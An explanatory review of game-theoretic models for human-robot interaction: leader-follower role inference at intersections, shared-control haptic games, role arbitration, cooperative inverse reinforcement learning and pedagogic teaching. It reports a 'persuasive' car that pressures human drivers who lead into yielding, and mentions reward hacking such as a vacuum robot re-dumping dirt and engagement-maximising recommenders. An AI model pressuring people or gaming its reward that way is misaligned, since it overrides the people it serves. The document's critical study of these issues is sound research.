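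If the follower has several equally good paths, the leader prepares for the one that is worst for the leader. In the merging game, a driver's worst payoff is 0 for yielding and −10 for holding speed, so a follower yields. A leader expects this and holds speed. Unlike a Stackelberg follower, this follower plays safe without having seen the leader's move. The model allows both players to choose the same role.

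The car infers the driver's role much as Schwarting and colleagues' car infers a driver's angle, from how far its predictions miss:

$$b_t(\rho)\propto\mathcal{N}\big(x_t-\hat{x}_t(\rho);\,0,\,W\big)\,b_{t-1}(\rho).$$

Here $\hat{x}_t(\rho)$ is the state the car predicted if the driver had role $\rho$, $x_t$ is the state it observed, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution with spread $W$.

The model assumes that the driver is making the same inference about the car and prefers the opposite role. If the driver thinks that the car is probably leading, then

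$$P(\text{driver leads next})=(1-p)\,P(\text{driver leads now}),$$

where $p$ is the driver's willingness to switch. A driver who thinks that the car is probably following switches towards leading in the same way.

The car plans five seconds ahead in two stages. The predicted driver keeps one role during the first stage, then judges the car by its actions so far and may switch. With two possible roles in each stage, there are four possible futures. From a small set of candidate paths, the car picks the one with the best average reward over these futures, excluding any path with more than a 2% probability of coming within 7.5 metres of the other vehicle. The comparison takes into account that approaching the intersection like a leader makes the driver more likely to follow in the second stage.

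He and colleagues simulated an intersection where whoever reaches the line first has the right of way, with 1,000 runs per setting. These are some of the results for drivers who started as leaders:

| Car's planner | Driver's willingness to switch | Car's estimate of it | Runs in which the car went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no persuasion | 1 | not used | 0% |
| Persuasive | 1 | 1 | 87.8% |
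| Persuasive | 0.3 | 1 | 78.1% |
| Persuasive | 1 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| Persuasive | 1 | 0.95 | 0% |

There were no collisions. The last two rows make sense when compared with the 2% safety limit, which He and colleagues also link to the drop. If the car estimates the driver's willingness at 0.95, it calculates a 5% chance that the driver will keep leading, so it can't plan to go first. At 0.98, that chance is 2%, exactly at the limit.

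Persuasion therefore depends on the car being almost certain that drivers will give in, and the safety limit doesn't check whether that certainty is justified. In the third row, the car believed that the driver would always switch, although the true probability was 0.3, and it went ahead. This probably worked because the simulated driver had a new chance to switch at every step. After ten such chances, a driver with a willingness of 0.3 is still leading only about 3% of the time. A real driver who is determined to go first may never switch.

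All the drivers in the study were simulated and behaved according to the model. Each time the car replans, it assumes that the driver has no opinion yet about the car's role, so it doesn't account for a driver who has been watching it approach or who met the same kind of car the day before.

In this design, the car can recognise that a person is leading and still try to persuade them to let it go first. Drivers who started as leaders went first in every run without persuasion, but in only 12.2% of runs when the car tried to persuade them and judged their willingness correctly.

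### Pushing the same object without a leader

Leader and follower roles can appear even when two people act at the same time, as when they carry a table, rather than taking turns as drivers can at an intersection. Liu, Leib and colleagues (2025), in *Partner-sourced haptic feedback rather than environmental inputs drives coordination improvement*, had 15 pairs of people tilt a virtual board to roll a ball to a target, with each person controlling one end. Partners couldn't see or talk to each other and had the same information and leverage. They still became leaders and followers, and the balance between them changed during the experiment. Feeling the forces from a partner's movements improved their coordination but didn't make them faster.

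Li, Carboni and colleagues built a robot for this kind of contact without making either player the leader ("Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction", *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019). In a differential game, the players act continuously and their actions set how fast the state changes. Drnach and Ting (2019), in *Ask this robot for a helping hand*, describe the task, in which a person moves a handle on the end of a robot arm to a target that the robot also knows. Earlier robots had either overpowered the person to reduce the error, which could injure them, or let the person move the arm freely, which could make the error larger. The new robot estimated how the person responds to errors and adjusted its own effort to match.

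Zou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Human-Robot-Human Physical Interaction Based on N-Player Game Theory*, set out the equations for a similar robot that works with two people. They become simple with one person, one dimension and no inertia. Let $e$ be the distance from the handle to the target. The forces of the robot and the person, $u_R$ and $u_H$, change it at the rate

$$\dot e=u_R+u_H,$$

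and each player minimises a quadratic cost:

$$J_R=\int_0^\infty(q_Re^2+u_R^2)\,dt,\qquad J_H=\int_0^\infty(q_He^2+u_H^2)\,dt.$$

The weight $q$ says how much a player minds error compared with effort. The best strategy for each is to push against the error in proportion to its size, so $u_R=-k_Re$ and $u_H=-k_He$. If each player treats the other's $k$ as fixed, their best responses satisfy

$$k_R^2+2k_Hk_R=q_R,\qquad k_H^2+2k_Rk_H=q_H.$$

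A pair of values that satisfies both equations is a Nash equilibrium. If both weights are 3, both players push with $k=1$. Either player alone would push with $k=\sqrt3\approx1.73$. Their combined $k$ is 2, so together they reach the target faster, and each exerts less force for a given error.

To find the equilibrium, the robot has to know how the person pushes. In ASME's *Game Theory Helps Robot Design*, Li explains that the robot knows how much motion a given motor input creates, so it can predict how far the handle will move and attribute any difference to the person. Suppose the handle is 10 centimetres from the target and moving at 15 centimetres per second, when the robot's own push would move it at 10. The person must be contributing 5, so $k_H=0.5$. The robot's best response is to raise its own $k_R$ from 1 to 1.30. The person's push also implies a weight $q_H$ of 1.25, and once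 both players have adjusted to each other, they settle at $k_R=1.38$ and $k_H=0.40$, where the robot supplies most of the push because the person minds the error less than it does.

This estimate divides the person's force by the error, so it fails when there is no error. Hafs and colleagues call this a paradox of the earlier methods, which couldn't identify a person's costs when the task was going well. Their wrist exoskeleton avoids the problem by planning a limited time ahead.

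### From helping to competing

Li and colleagues simulated people whose strategy changed slowly, as it might when someone regains strength, or varied a lot, as it might after an injury. They then tested the robot on healthy people. According to Drnach and Ting, the robot gave more help when someone was too weak to complete the reach, and moved automatically from helping to competing as the person improved.

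In the one-dimensional game, one rule can make the robot either help or resist the person. Zou and colleagues divide the effort by keeping the sum of the players' weights constant. If the sum is 6 and the person's weight is 3, the robot's is also 3 and it helps. If the person's weight rises to 8, the robot's becomes −2, so its cost function falls as the error grows. At the new equilibrium, the robot pushes the handle slightly away from the target ($k_R=-0.33$), and the person pushes with $k_H=3.18$, harder than the 2.83 they would use alone. This resistance is useful in physical training but unhelpful to someone who only wants to put a box on a shelf.

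Hafs and colleagues tested how quickly a robot can tell that someone has stopped contributing. Ten people wearing the exoskeleton followed a moving target with their wrist, working for one minute and staying passive for another. The robot's estimate of how much they cared about tracking error levelled off after about 15 seconds of work and fell quickly when they went passive. Fifteen seconds is fast enough for an exercise session but would be far too slow at an intersection.

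In another of their experiments, 20 people used the exoskeleton at several levels of assistance. At the highest level, the robot took the lead, people became more passive, and the consistent differences in individual style seen at lower levels disappeared. People tracked the target's position about as accurately at every level. An observer therefore can't tell from good task results who is leading, and a therapist who looked only at accuracy could miss that a patient had almost stopped exercising.

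### Moving the lead during a task

Sometimes the person knows more than the robot at one point in a task and less at another. In *Human–Robot Role Arbitration via Differential Game Theory*, Franceschi, Pedrocchi and Beschi (2023) built a controller that shifts the lead back and forth while a person and a robot arm carry an object together. Whoever leads has more influence over where the object goes. The researchers decided against a Stackelberg game because one player would always have to anticipate the other, which is hard to implement when both act at once.

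While the person leads, the two players share one cost,

$$J=\alpha J_H+(1-\alpha)J_R,$$

and $\alpha$ sets how much the person's cost counts. Say both mind errors equally, and the person wants to pass 20 centimetres to the left of the robot's planned path. With $\alpha=0.8$ the controller aims 16 centimetres to the left, and with $\alpha=0.6$ it aims 12. When $\alpha$ falls below 0.5, the robot stops using the shared cost and plays a Nash equilibrium of the kind described above, pulling the object back to its own path.

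A set of rules determines $\alpha$ from moment to moment. The value is low when the arm is near an obstacle, the limit of its reach, a position in which it can't move freely, or the final target. Otherwise it is higher, and the person leads.

Five people tried the controller on an industrial arm. The researchers compared the controller with manual guidance, in which the arm goes wherever the person pushes it, and with impedance control, in which a virtual spring pulls the arm back to its planned path.

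| Task | Manual guidance | Impedance control | Role arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an obstacle that only the robot knows about | Hit the obstacle; least force | Nearly always avoided it; most force | Nearly always avoided it; force in between |
| Avoid an obstacle that only the person knows about | Avoided it, but two people overextended the arm and triggered an emergency stop | Avoided it, but sometimes left the safe area; most force | Avoided it and kept best to the safe area; about as much force as manual guidance |
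| Visit an extra point that only the person knows about | Reached it accurately | Failed to reach it; most force | Reached it about as accurately as manual guidance, with less force |

Manual guidance was the least accurate at the final target in all three tasks, and the other two controllers were about equally accurate there. Role arbitration was the only controller that handled all three tasks, though it wasn't the best on every measure.

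Five people are too few to say much about the size of these differences. The participants also knew the robot might take control, and the researchers had asked them to let it lead when they felt this happening. The low forces come partly from that instruction, and someone who resisted would have had to push harder.

A more basic weakness is that the rules for $\alpha$ depend on where the arm is, not on who is better informed. In the tests, the things only the person knew about lay between the start and the target, where the rules usually let the person lead. If the person had seen a toolbox beside the target and the robot had not, the robot would have taken over just as its plan became dangerous.

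### When the person has a different goal

Role inference is attractive for value alignment because it lets a robot give way to someone who is leading before it has worked out what they want. If a driver speeds up to close a gap, the robot lets them go first. If a worker steers a panel around a hazard that the robot can't see, the robot helps with the detour. This only works if the robot's objective makes it give way, and the persuasive car's objective made it do the opposite.

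Role inference also doesn't show whether the robot is working on the right task. The handle game assumes that both players have the same target, and if they don't, the robot can badly misread the person's force. Suppose both push with $k=1$, but the person wants to stop 20 centimetres to one side of the robot's target. The handle comes to rest halfway, with the two pushing against each other. The robot measures an error of 10 centimetres, which the person's force keeps from shrinking. It calculates $k_H=-1$, mistaking the person's different goal for an attempt to increase the error. If its weight is still 3, its best response is to raise its own $k_R$ from 1 to 3, which drags the handle to 5 centimetres from the robot's target. The person now pushes harder to get back, the robot's next estimate is $k_H=-3$, and it increases its force again.

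Franceschi and colleagues avoid this mistake by estimating a separate target for the person, which moves in the direction the person pushes. Their robot can therefore follow someone to a place that wasn't in its plan. But it can't detect whether that place is the right one, so it will help a worker who has misread a label and is carrying a panel to the wrong bay as smoothly as one who has read it correctly.

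## A robot that learns what the person wants: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A robot that doesn't know what a worker is trying to achieve may help carry a panel to the wrong bay. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game in which the robot and the person both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is.

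Researchers now call this an assistance game. The robot has to learn about the reward parameter θ from what the person does. In an interview on an AI risk podcast (Filan, 2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as the simplest base case of an assistance game. He said real situations involve many people, changing rewards and far more hidden information.

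*AssistanceZero* (2025) traces assistance games both to CIRL and to the hidden-goal Markov decision process of Fern and colleagues. Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the robot's environment, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who introduced CIRL, made the person a player who can change how they act to help the robot learn what they want.

### Making coffee without wanting it

People are bad at writing down the right objective for a robot. If a vacuum robot earns a reward for cleaning up dirt, for example, its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

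Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's objective from their behaviour, so nobody has to write it down. Suppose a robot watches someone head for the coffee machine every morning and correctly infers that they want coffee. If the robot adopts the inferred reward function as its own, its goal will be to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that such a robot would wash its own face and try to drink the coffee, when it should be making coffee while the person washes.

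CIRL fixes this by giving the robot one permanent objective, which is to maximise the person's reward. Learning changes only its belief about what that reward is. The robot makes coffee because it believes the person wants some, and if it sees evidence that the person prefers tea, it loses nothing by changing its plans. (This is also the starting point for arguments about whether a robot would let people switch it off.)

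A harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. The robot might ask what a button does, or make undrinkable coffee on its first attempt. The standard framework doesn't model any of these behaviors.

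### The game, term by term

A CIRL game consists of

$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\{\mathcal A^H,\mathcal A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle.$$

In the paper's main example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes a much larger batch alone.

| Term | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal S$ | The possible states of the world | How many paperclips and staples the person owns, and which round it is |
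| $\mathcal A^H$ | The person's actions | Make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| $\mathcal A^R$ | The robot's actions | Make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ | The probability of each next state | New items join the stock |
| $\Theta$ | The possible reward parameters, of which one holds throughout | Any θ from 0 to 1 |
| $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ | The reward both players receive | θ per paperclip and 1 − θ per staple |
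| $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ | The probability of each starting state and parameter | Every θ is equally likely |
| $\gamma$ | How much later rewards count, from 0 to 1 | 1, so both rounds count in full |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. The person sees θ and the robot doesn't, though both know the probabilities behind the draw. At each step both players see the current state, choose their actions and then see what the other did. An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected total

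$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)\right].$$

Because both players receive the same reward, both gain whenever the robot learns something useful. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that teaching and learning emerge from optimal play in these games without being explicit objectives. The robot doesn't need a separate bonus for gathering information, as the car that nudged drivers to see whether they were paying attention did, because an assistance game already values information by how much it adds to the person's reward.

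The definition also makes the strong assumptions that the person knows θ exactly, that θ never changes, and that both players can see everything else about the world.

### Paperclips and staples

Suppose the person makes whatever is worth most at that moment, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by an expert. The expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and might make one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.

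A robot that expects an expert and sees two staples concludes that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. The paper proves that when the robot acts alone and can learn nothing more, its best policy is to act as if the average were the true value. At 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. Then 90 items of one kind are worth 45 and 50 of each are still worth 50, so it makes 50 of each.

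Consider a person with θ = 0.49, who very slightly prefers staples:

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The expert's choice is better by 0.02 in the first round and worse by 4.1 in the second. The person should therefore make one of each, even though this leads the robot to the slightly wrong belief that θ is 0.5.

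To find where the person should switch, compare the totals for any θ below 0.5. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $2(1-\theta)+90(1-\theta)=92(1-\theta)$, and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The two are equal when

$$92(1-\theta)=51,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{41}{92}\approx0.446.$$

By symmetry, the person should switch to two paperclips at $\theta=51/92\approx0.554$, and make one of each between the two thresholds. When the person behaves this way, two staples imply an average θ of about 0.22, which still favours 90 staples, and one of each still implies an average of 0.5. The robot therefore has no reason to change its replies, so each policy is a best response to the other.

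This proves that demonstrating like an expert can be the wrong way to teach a robot programmed to assume expert demonstrations, but the gain here is small. If every θ is equally likely, the person behaves differently from an expert about 11% of the time, which raises the average total from 69 to 69.27. Even if the robot were given θ directly, the average would be only 69.28.

In other tasks the loss is much larger. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) simulated a person and a robot preparing a meal together. The pair earned a reward only if they made the meal the person had in mind. A person who wants soup and cooks as if alone may start with meat or bread, which also go into a sandwich, so the robot learns little about which meal to make. A person who expects the robot to be watching starts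 with tomatoes, which don't go into the sandwich. When the person gave expert demonstrations, cooking as if alone, the pair failed to make the right meal up to half the time, while the optimal pair of policies always succeeded.

### Expert and instructive demonstrations on a grid

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself, using what it had inferred about the reward.

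Finding the best possible lesson is a hard planning problem, so the researchers used an approximation. Each square has a list of features, which measure how close it is to certain known points, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features with θ as the weights. The teacher picks the path

$$\tau^H=\arg\max_\tau\;\phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the total the robot would expect on average from a person with these weights. The first term rewards a valuable path, while the second penalises a path that would mislead the robot about the person's weights, with $\eta$ setting the strength of the penalty.

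On a map with two valuable areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where the best spot was. The instructive path visited both areas, so the robot learned much more about the whole map, which is useful to a robot that may start anywhere.

The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features. Their main measure was regret, which is how much less reward the robot got than it could have if it had known the true reward. They also measured how far the inferred reward was from the true one, and how far apart the paths predicted from the two rewards were. Instructive demonstrations did significantly better on all three measures, with either 3 or 10 features (p < .0001). On the two secondary measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features, perhaps because there was less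 to teach.

The experiment used a simulated teacher instead of people. The teacher was given the exact value of θ and the robot's learning algorithm, so the experiment measures what a well-informed teacher could achieve, not whether real people teach this way.

### Why a robot should expect some mistakes

The researchers also varied how reliable the robot expected its teacher to be, using a parameter λ that works like β in the noisily rational model. Regret was lowest at a moderate value of λ.

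For example, suppose one area is worth 1 per visit, and the robot is trying to learn whether a second is worth 0.9 or 0.1. If it expects random behaviour, it predicts that the person will make half of all visits to the second area in either case. If it expects perfect behaviour, it predicts no visits there in either case. If it assumes a reliability of 2, it predicts 45% of visits there if the second area is worth 0.9 and 14% if it is worth 0.1. The person can show the robot the second area's value by choosing how often to go there only under this last assumption, because only then do the robot's predictions depend on that value.

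Earlier work on reward learning had a different reason to avoid overestimating β, which was that people make mistakes. Here the teacher makes none, but a robot that expects perfection still learns less, because the teacher has fewer ways to show the robot which reward is the right one.

### Turning two players into one planner

Cooperative problems in which two players see different things are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen, and the possibilities multiply at every step. In a CIRL game, however, both players see the state and each other's actions, and only θ is hidden from the robot.

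Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the game to a one-player POMDP, in which the player is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is below 41/92, two paperclips if it is above 51/92, and otherwise one of each". The person looks up θ and follows the rule. The coordinator sees the resulting action, works out which values of θ could have led to it, and updates its belief about θ.

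The hidden state of this problem is the pair $(s,\theta)$, so it has $|\mathcal S|\cdot|\Theta|$ possible values however long the game runs. The paper proves that the coordinator can match the total reward of any pair of policies in the original game. There is therefore an optimal pair in which the robot's policy depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, and the person's policy depends only on those and θ itself.

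The person also has to track the robot's belief, because it determines whether a lesson is worth giving. If the robot already knew that θ was 0.49, the person could make two staples and keep the extra 0.02. The person can in principle work out what the robot believes, because the person has seen everything the robot has seen.

The reduced problem can still be enormous because the coordinator has to choose among rules. If θ could take ten values in the office-supplies game, there would be $3^{10}=59{,}049$ rules for the person, and with the robot's three actions the coordinator would have 177,147 options at every step. In general, the coordinator has $|\mathcal A^H|^{|\Theta|}|\mathcal A^R|$ options at each step.

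Malik and colleagues avoided searching through the rules. Once the planner has fixed how the robot will reply to each of the person's actions, it can calculate directly what a person with each θ would do, so it only has to search the robot's actions. In the cooking game with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one took less than half a second even with six. The new method also works for people who make mistakes, as long as the planner has a model of how their choices depend on the value of each action.

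Even so, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe planning over beliefs as intractable for a robot that has to decide as it goes. They solve the problem exactly for a class of tasks in which one action can settle what the person wants. (*AssistanceZero* takes on a game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, where earlier work had around ten or fewer.)

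### What the coordinator takes for granted

The result depends on the imaginary coordinator giving both players their policies before the person learns θ, and on both players then following them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that nobody can program a person in this way, but that the solution might help train people to be better teachers.

The office-supplies game can go wrong if the players settle on a worse code or use different codes. Suppose they agree that two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". A person with θ = 0.1 then makes two paperclips and the robot makes 90 staples, for a total of 81.2, compared with 82.8 under the ordinary code. The reversed code is slightly worse, but neither player can do better by dropping it alone, so it is also an equilibrium. If the person uses the ordinary code and the robot uses the reversed one, the person makes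 two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and the total falls to 10.8.

Many signals, unlike those in the staples example, have no natural meaning. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who helps a robot choose among options but doesn't know at first which is best. If the person uses actions purely as a code, the pair can learn as fast as possible. But if the robot interprets the code differently than the person does, the results can be arbitrarily bad.

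In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked how well two players can do if they have to find a code as they play. In their model, what the person wants can change from round to round. The person sees it and acts, the assistant sees only the action and replies, and both then see the reward. The person's algorithm uses past rounds to work out a good pair of policies, then plays the person's policy from that pair, changing it as rarely as possible. For each of the person's actions, the assistant's algorithm keeps a separate record of which replies have worked well, and it adapts when the person's policy changes.

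Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

Agreeing on something in advance still helps a great deal. Without agreement, the bound on the average shortfall from the 63% mark shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code for announcing new policies, it takes about 100 times as many. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm, which brings back part of the original difficulty because the designer of an assistant controls only one of the two players.

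### Who moves first

In the merging game, whoever led got 3 and the other player got 1. Leading gives no such advantage when both players have the same payoffs. As Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note, the best equilibrium of such a game is also each player's Stackelberg equilibrium. If the leader commits to its policy from the best pair, the other player can do no better than to follow the other policy in that pair.

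The order of moves in an assistance game determines what the robot knows when it acts. In the original definition, both players choose at the same time, so the robot can use what it learns from the person's action only at the next step. If the person and the robot made their office supplies simultaneously, the robot would have to rely on its initial belief and make 50 of each, for an average total of 51.5. When the person goes first, the average is 69.27.

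Later versions often have the person act first. In the models of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac and of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the person does so at every step, and the robot updates its belief about what the person wants before it responds. The person is then both the leader and the player whose interests count.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order, so the robot moves first, without knowing the reward. The person, who knows the reward perfectly, sees the robot's action and makes the best response. Both receive the same reward, and the robot tries to learn the best action over many rounds.

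A helpful expert turns out to be a mixed blessing. Suppose the robot picks a direction $a$, the right direction is θ, and the person decides how far to take over, from $b=0$ (not at all) to $b=1$ (completely). In one version of their example the reward is

$$(1-b)\,(\theta\cdot a)+0.9\,b.$$

The product $\theta\cdot a$ is 1 when the robot's direction is exactly right and falls as the error grows. Whenever the product is below 0.9, the person takes over completely and both players get 0.9. Every direction more than about 26 degrees off therefore gets the same response and reward, so the robot can't tell whether its guesses are improving. A random guess falls within that angle about one time in 7 in two dimensions, one time in 20 in three dimensions, and roughly one time in 12,500 in ten dimensions.

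Zhao and colleagues call this the curse of expertise and prove that in the worst case the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Their practical example is a self-driving car that changes lanes aggressively. Other drivers brake or swerve, so nobody crashes and the car gets no sign that it did anything wrong.

In other tasks, watching the expert makes learning much faster. If a robot drops goods somewhere in a warehouse and the person carries them the rest of the way, the person's route ends at the right place, so a robot that sees it without error needs to see it only once. Watching helps only when the person's response depends on what the robot doesn't know. A swerve, for example, shows only that the driver wanted to avoid a crash.

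The expert in this model considers only the current round. An expert who also considered later rounds might allow a harmless mistake so that the robot could learn from it, much as the table-clearing robot deliberately failed to lift a bottle to teach its partner. Zhao and colleagues leave open how such an expert should behave. In a CIRL game, the optimal policy already accounts for the trade-off between a loss now and the benefit of a better-informed robot later, as in the example of the person who makes one of each item.

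### How this differs from employing somebody

Economists study a similar relationship in the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent, such as an employee, to act in the principal's interest. The employee has their own interests, so the employer has to design incentives. These often go wrong because people do what they are paid for, which may not be what the employer wanted.

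A worker who finds staples tedious to make may know that the employer prefers them and still make paperclips, unless the pay makes up for the tedium. Telling the worker more about what the employer wants won't change that preference. A robot in a CIRL game has no such preference, and if it knew θ it would make the right things without an incentive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the principal knowing something that the agent doesn't.

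That is true inside the game, because the definition gives the robot the person's reward, but it is less true of the systems people build. In the 2021 thesis, Hadfield-Menell applies the term "principal-agent" to AI systems whose designers gave them an incomplete objective. Recommendation systems that maximise engagement, for example, have promoted polarising and addictive material. The designers of such a system may come to understand very well what its users want, but the system will keep optimising engagement until they, like the employer, change what it is rewarded for.

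## People who teach and robots that expect to be taught

A person might make one staple and one paperclip so that a robot will get the next batch right, even though this would make little sense if nobody were watching. Researchers call a person who teaches this way pedagogic. A pragmatic robot assumes the person chose each action partly to inform it, while a literal robot interprets each action as if the person were working alone.

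People act differently when somebody is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked 60 people to cross a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. One group just did the task. The researchers told the other group that somebody would learn from watching their route and then cross a different grid.

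People in the second group took detours through the safe colours and looped back over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the first group, and won about as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which did not account for teaching, learned the true rewards better from their routes than from the first group's.

### Waiting as a signal

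In an example from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a person wants soup, but the robot helping in the kitchen believes the goal is salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread, and only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn the person does nothing. A literal robot does not infer from this that the person wants soup. A pragmatic robot that sees the same behavior reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup and finishes the meal.

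In the model behind this example, the person is noisily rational and takes the robot's belief $b$ into account:

$$\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\propto e^{\beta Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)},\qquad b'(\theta)\propto \pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\,b(\theta).$$

$Q$ is the total reward the team can expect. It depends on the robot's next belief, $b'$, which depends on how the person chooses actions, which in turn depends on $Q$. A solution is therefore a fixed point, where the person's way of acting and the robot's way of interpreting those actions are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues found it by working backwards from the end of the task.

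With four possible recipes and fairly reliable simulated people ($\beta=5$), a person who taught and a robot that expected to be taught cooked the right meal 97% of the time. A person who worked as if alone and a literal robot did so 46% of the time. With very erratic people ($\beta=1$), the success rates were 29% and 24%. The comparison changes both players at once, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from the person's teaching or from how the robot interpreted it.

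The calculation is also slow. The faster method of Malik and colleagues values each of the person's actions under a plan $\sigma$, which fixes the robot's current action $a_R$ and its replies:

$$Q_H(s,a_H,\sigma)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_H,a_R)\,\alpha_{\sigma(a_H)}(s'),$$

where $\alpha_{\sigma(a_H)}(s')$ is the value of carrying on with that reply from state $s'$. The planner already has these values from working backwards, so Malik and colleagues could solve a cooking game with about $10^{10}$ states. Waiting turned up as a signal there too: somebody who wanted a sandwich did nothing on the first turn, because any ingredient was more likely to confuse the robot.

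Even this method is too slow for a robot that must respond as it works, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac studied tasks in which a single action can reveal the goal.

### Two blocks left to place

In one example, a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person wants either an L, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

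| Person, then robot | Payoff if the person wants the wide shape | Payoff if the person wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Somebody working alone who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side. Somebody who wants the L can do either first, so a literal robot expects each half the time. If the robot's initial belief in the wide shape is $b$ and it sees a block go to the side, its belief becomes

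$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

With $b=0.25$ this is 0.4, so the robot still thinks the L is more likely. It puts its block on top and completes an L. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the L and puts its block at the side, which also makes an L, so a person who wants the wide shape can't get it either way.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. The person can't overcome it by choosing more carefully, because the robot's belief is 0.4 even when it assumes the person is perfectly rational. The same thing happens for any $b$ below 1/3. More generally, suppose $k$ actions are tied for best under the true goal, and all of them are among the $m$ actions tied for best under the only other goal. The literal robot's belief in the true goal then can't rise above $mb/(mb+k(1-b))$ in one step.

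### A chain of four models

The pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling by reasoning through a chain of models, each built on the one before:

1. A person acts alone and ignores the robot.
2. A literal robot learns from that person's actions.
3. A pedagogic person predicts how the literal robot will reply to each action.
4. A pragmatic robot reads each action as the pedagogic person's choice.

Only the pragmatic robot acts in the real task. The other three exist inside its calculation.

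The pedagogic person values an action by averaging over the literal robot's replies:

$$Q_{\text{ped}}(a_H;\theta)=\sum_{a_R}P_{\text{lit}}(a_R\mid a_H)\,Q(a_H,a_R;\theta).$$

The literal robot in this calculation makes occasional mistakes. Take $b=0.25$ and give that robot a reliability of 1. After a block at the side, it values its own two options at 1.2 (top) and 0.8 (side), so it chooses the side with probability $1/(1+e^{0.4})\approx0.40$. After a block on top, it chooses the side with probability 0.88. The person's options are then worth:

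| Person's block | If they want the wide shape | If they want the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Somebody who wants the wide shape should start at the side, and somebody who wants the L should now start on top. If people follow this reliably, only somebody who wants the wide shape will put a block at the side, so seeing one there raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.25 to 1. The robot puts its own block at the side in either case, so the person's block decides which shape they build.

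The signal depends on the literal robot's mistakes. If that robot never erred, someone who wanted the L would get 2 from either start and have no reason to prefer the top. If it rarely errs, the difference is tiny, and the pragmatic robot can depend on it only if people are extremely reliable. When the literal robot's reliability is 1, the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape passes one half once the person's $\beta$ exceeds about 1.65, but raising that reliability to 10 raises the threshold to about 31. A designer can choose the lower reliability because the literal robot is imaginary, but only evidence about people can show whether they draw such distinctions.

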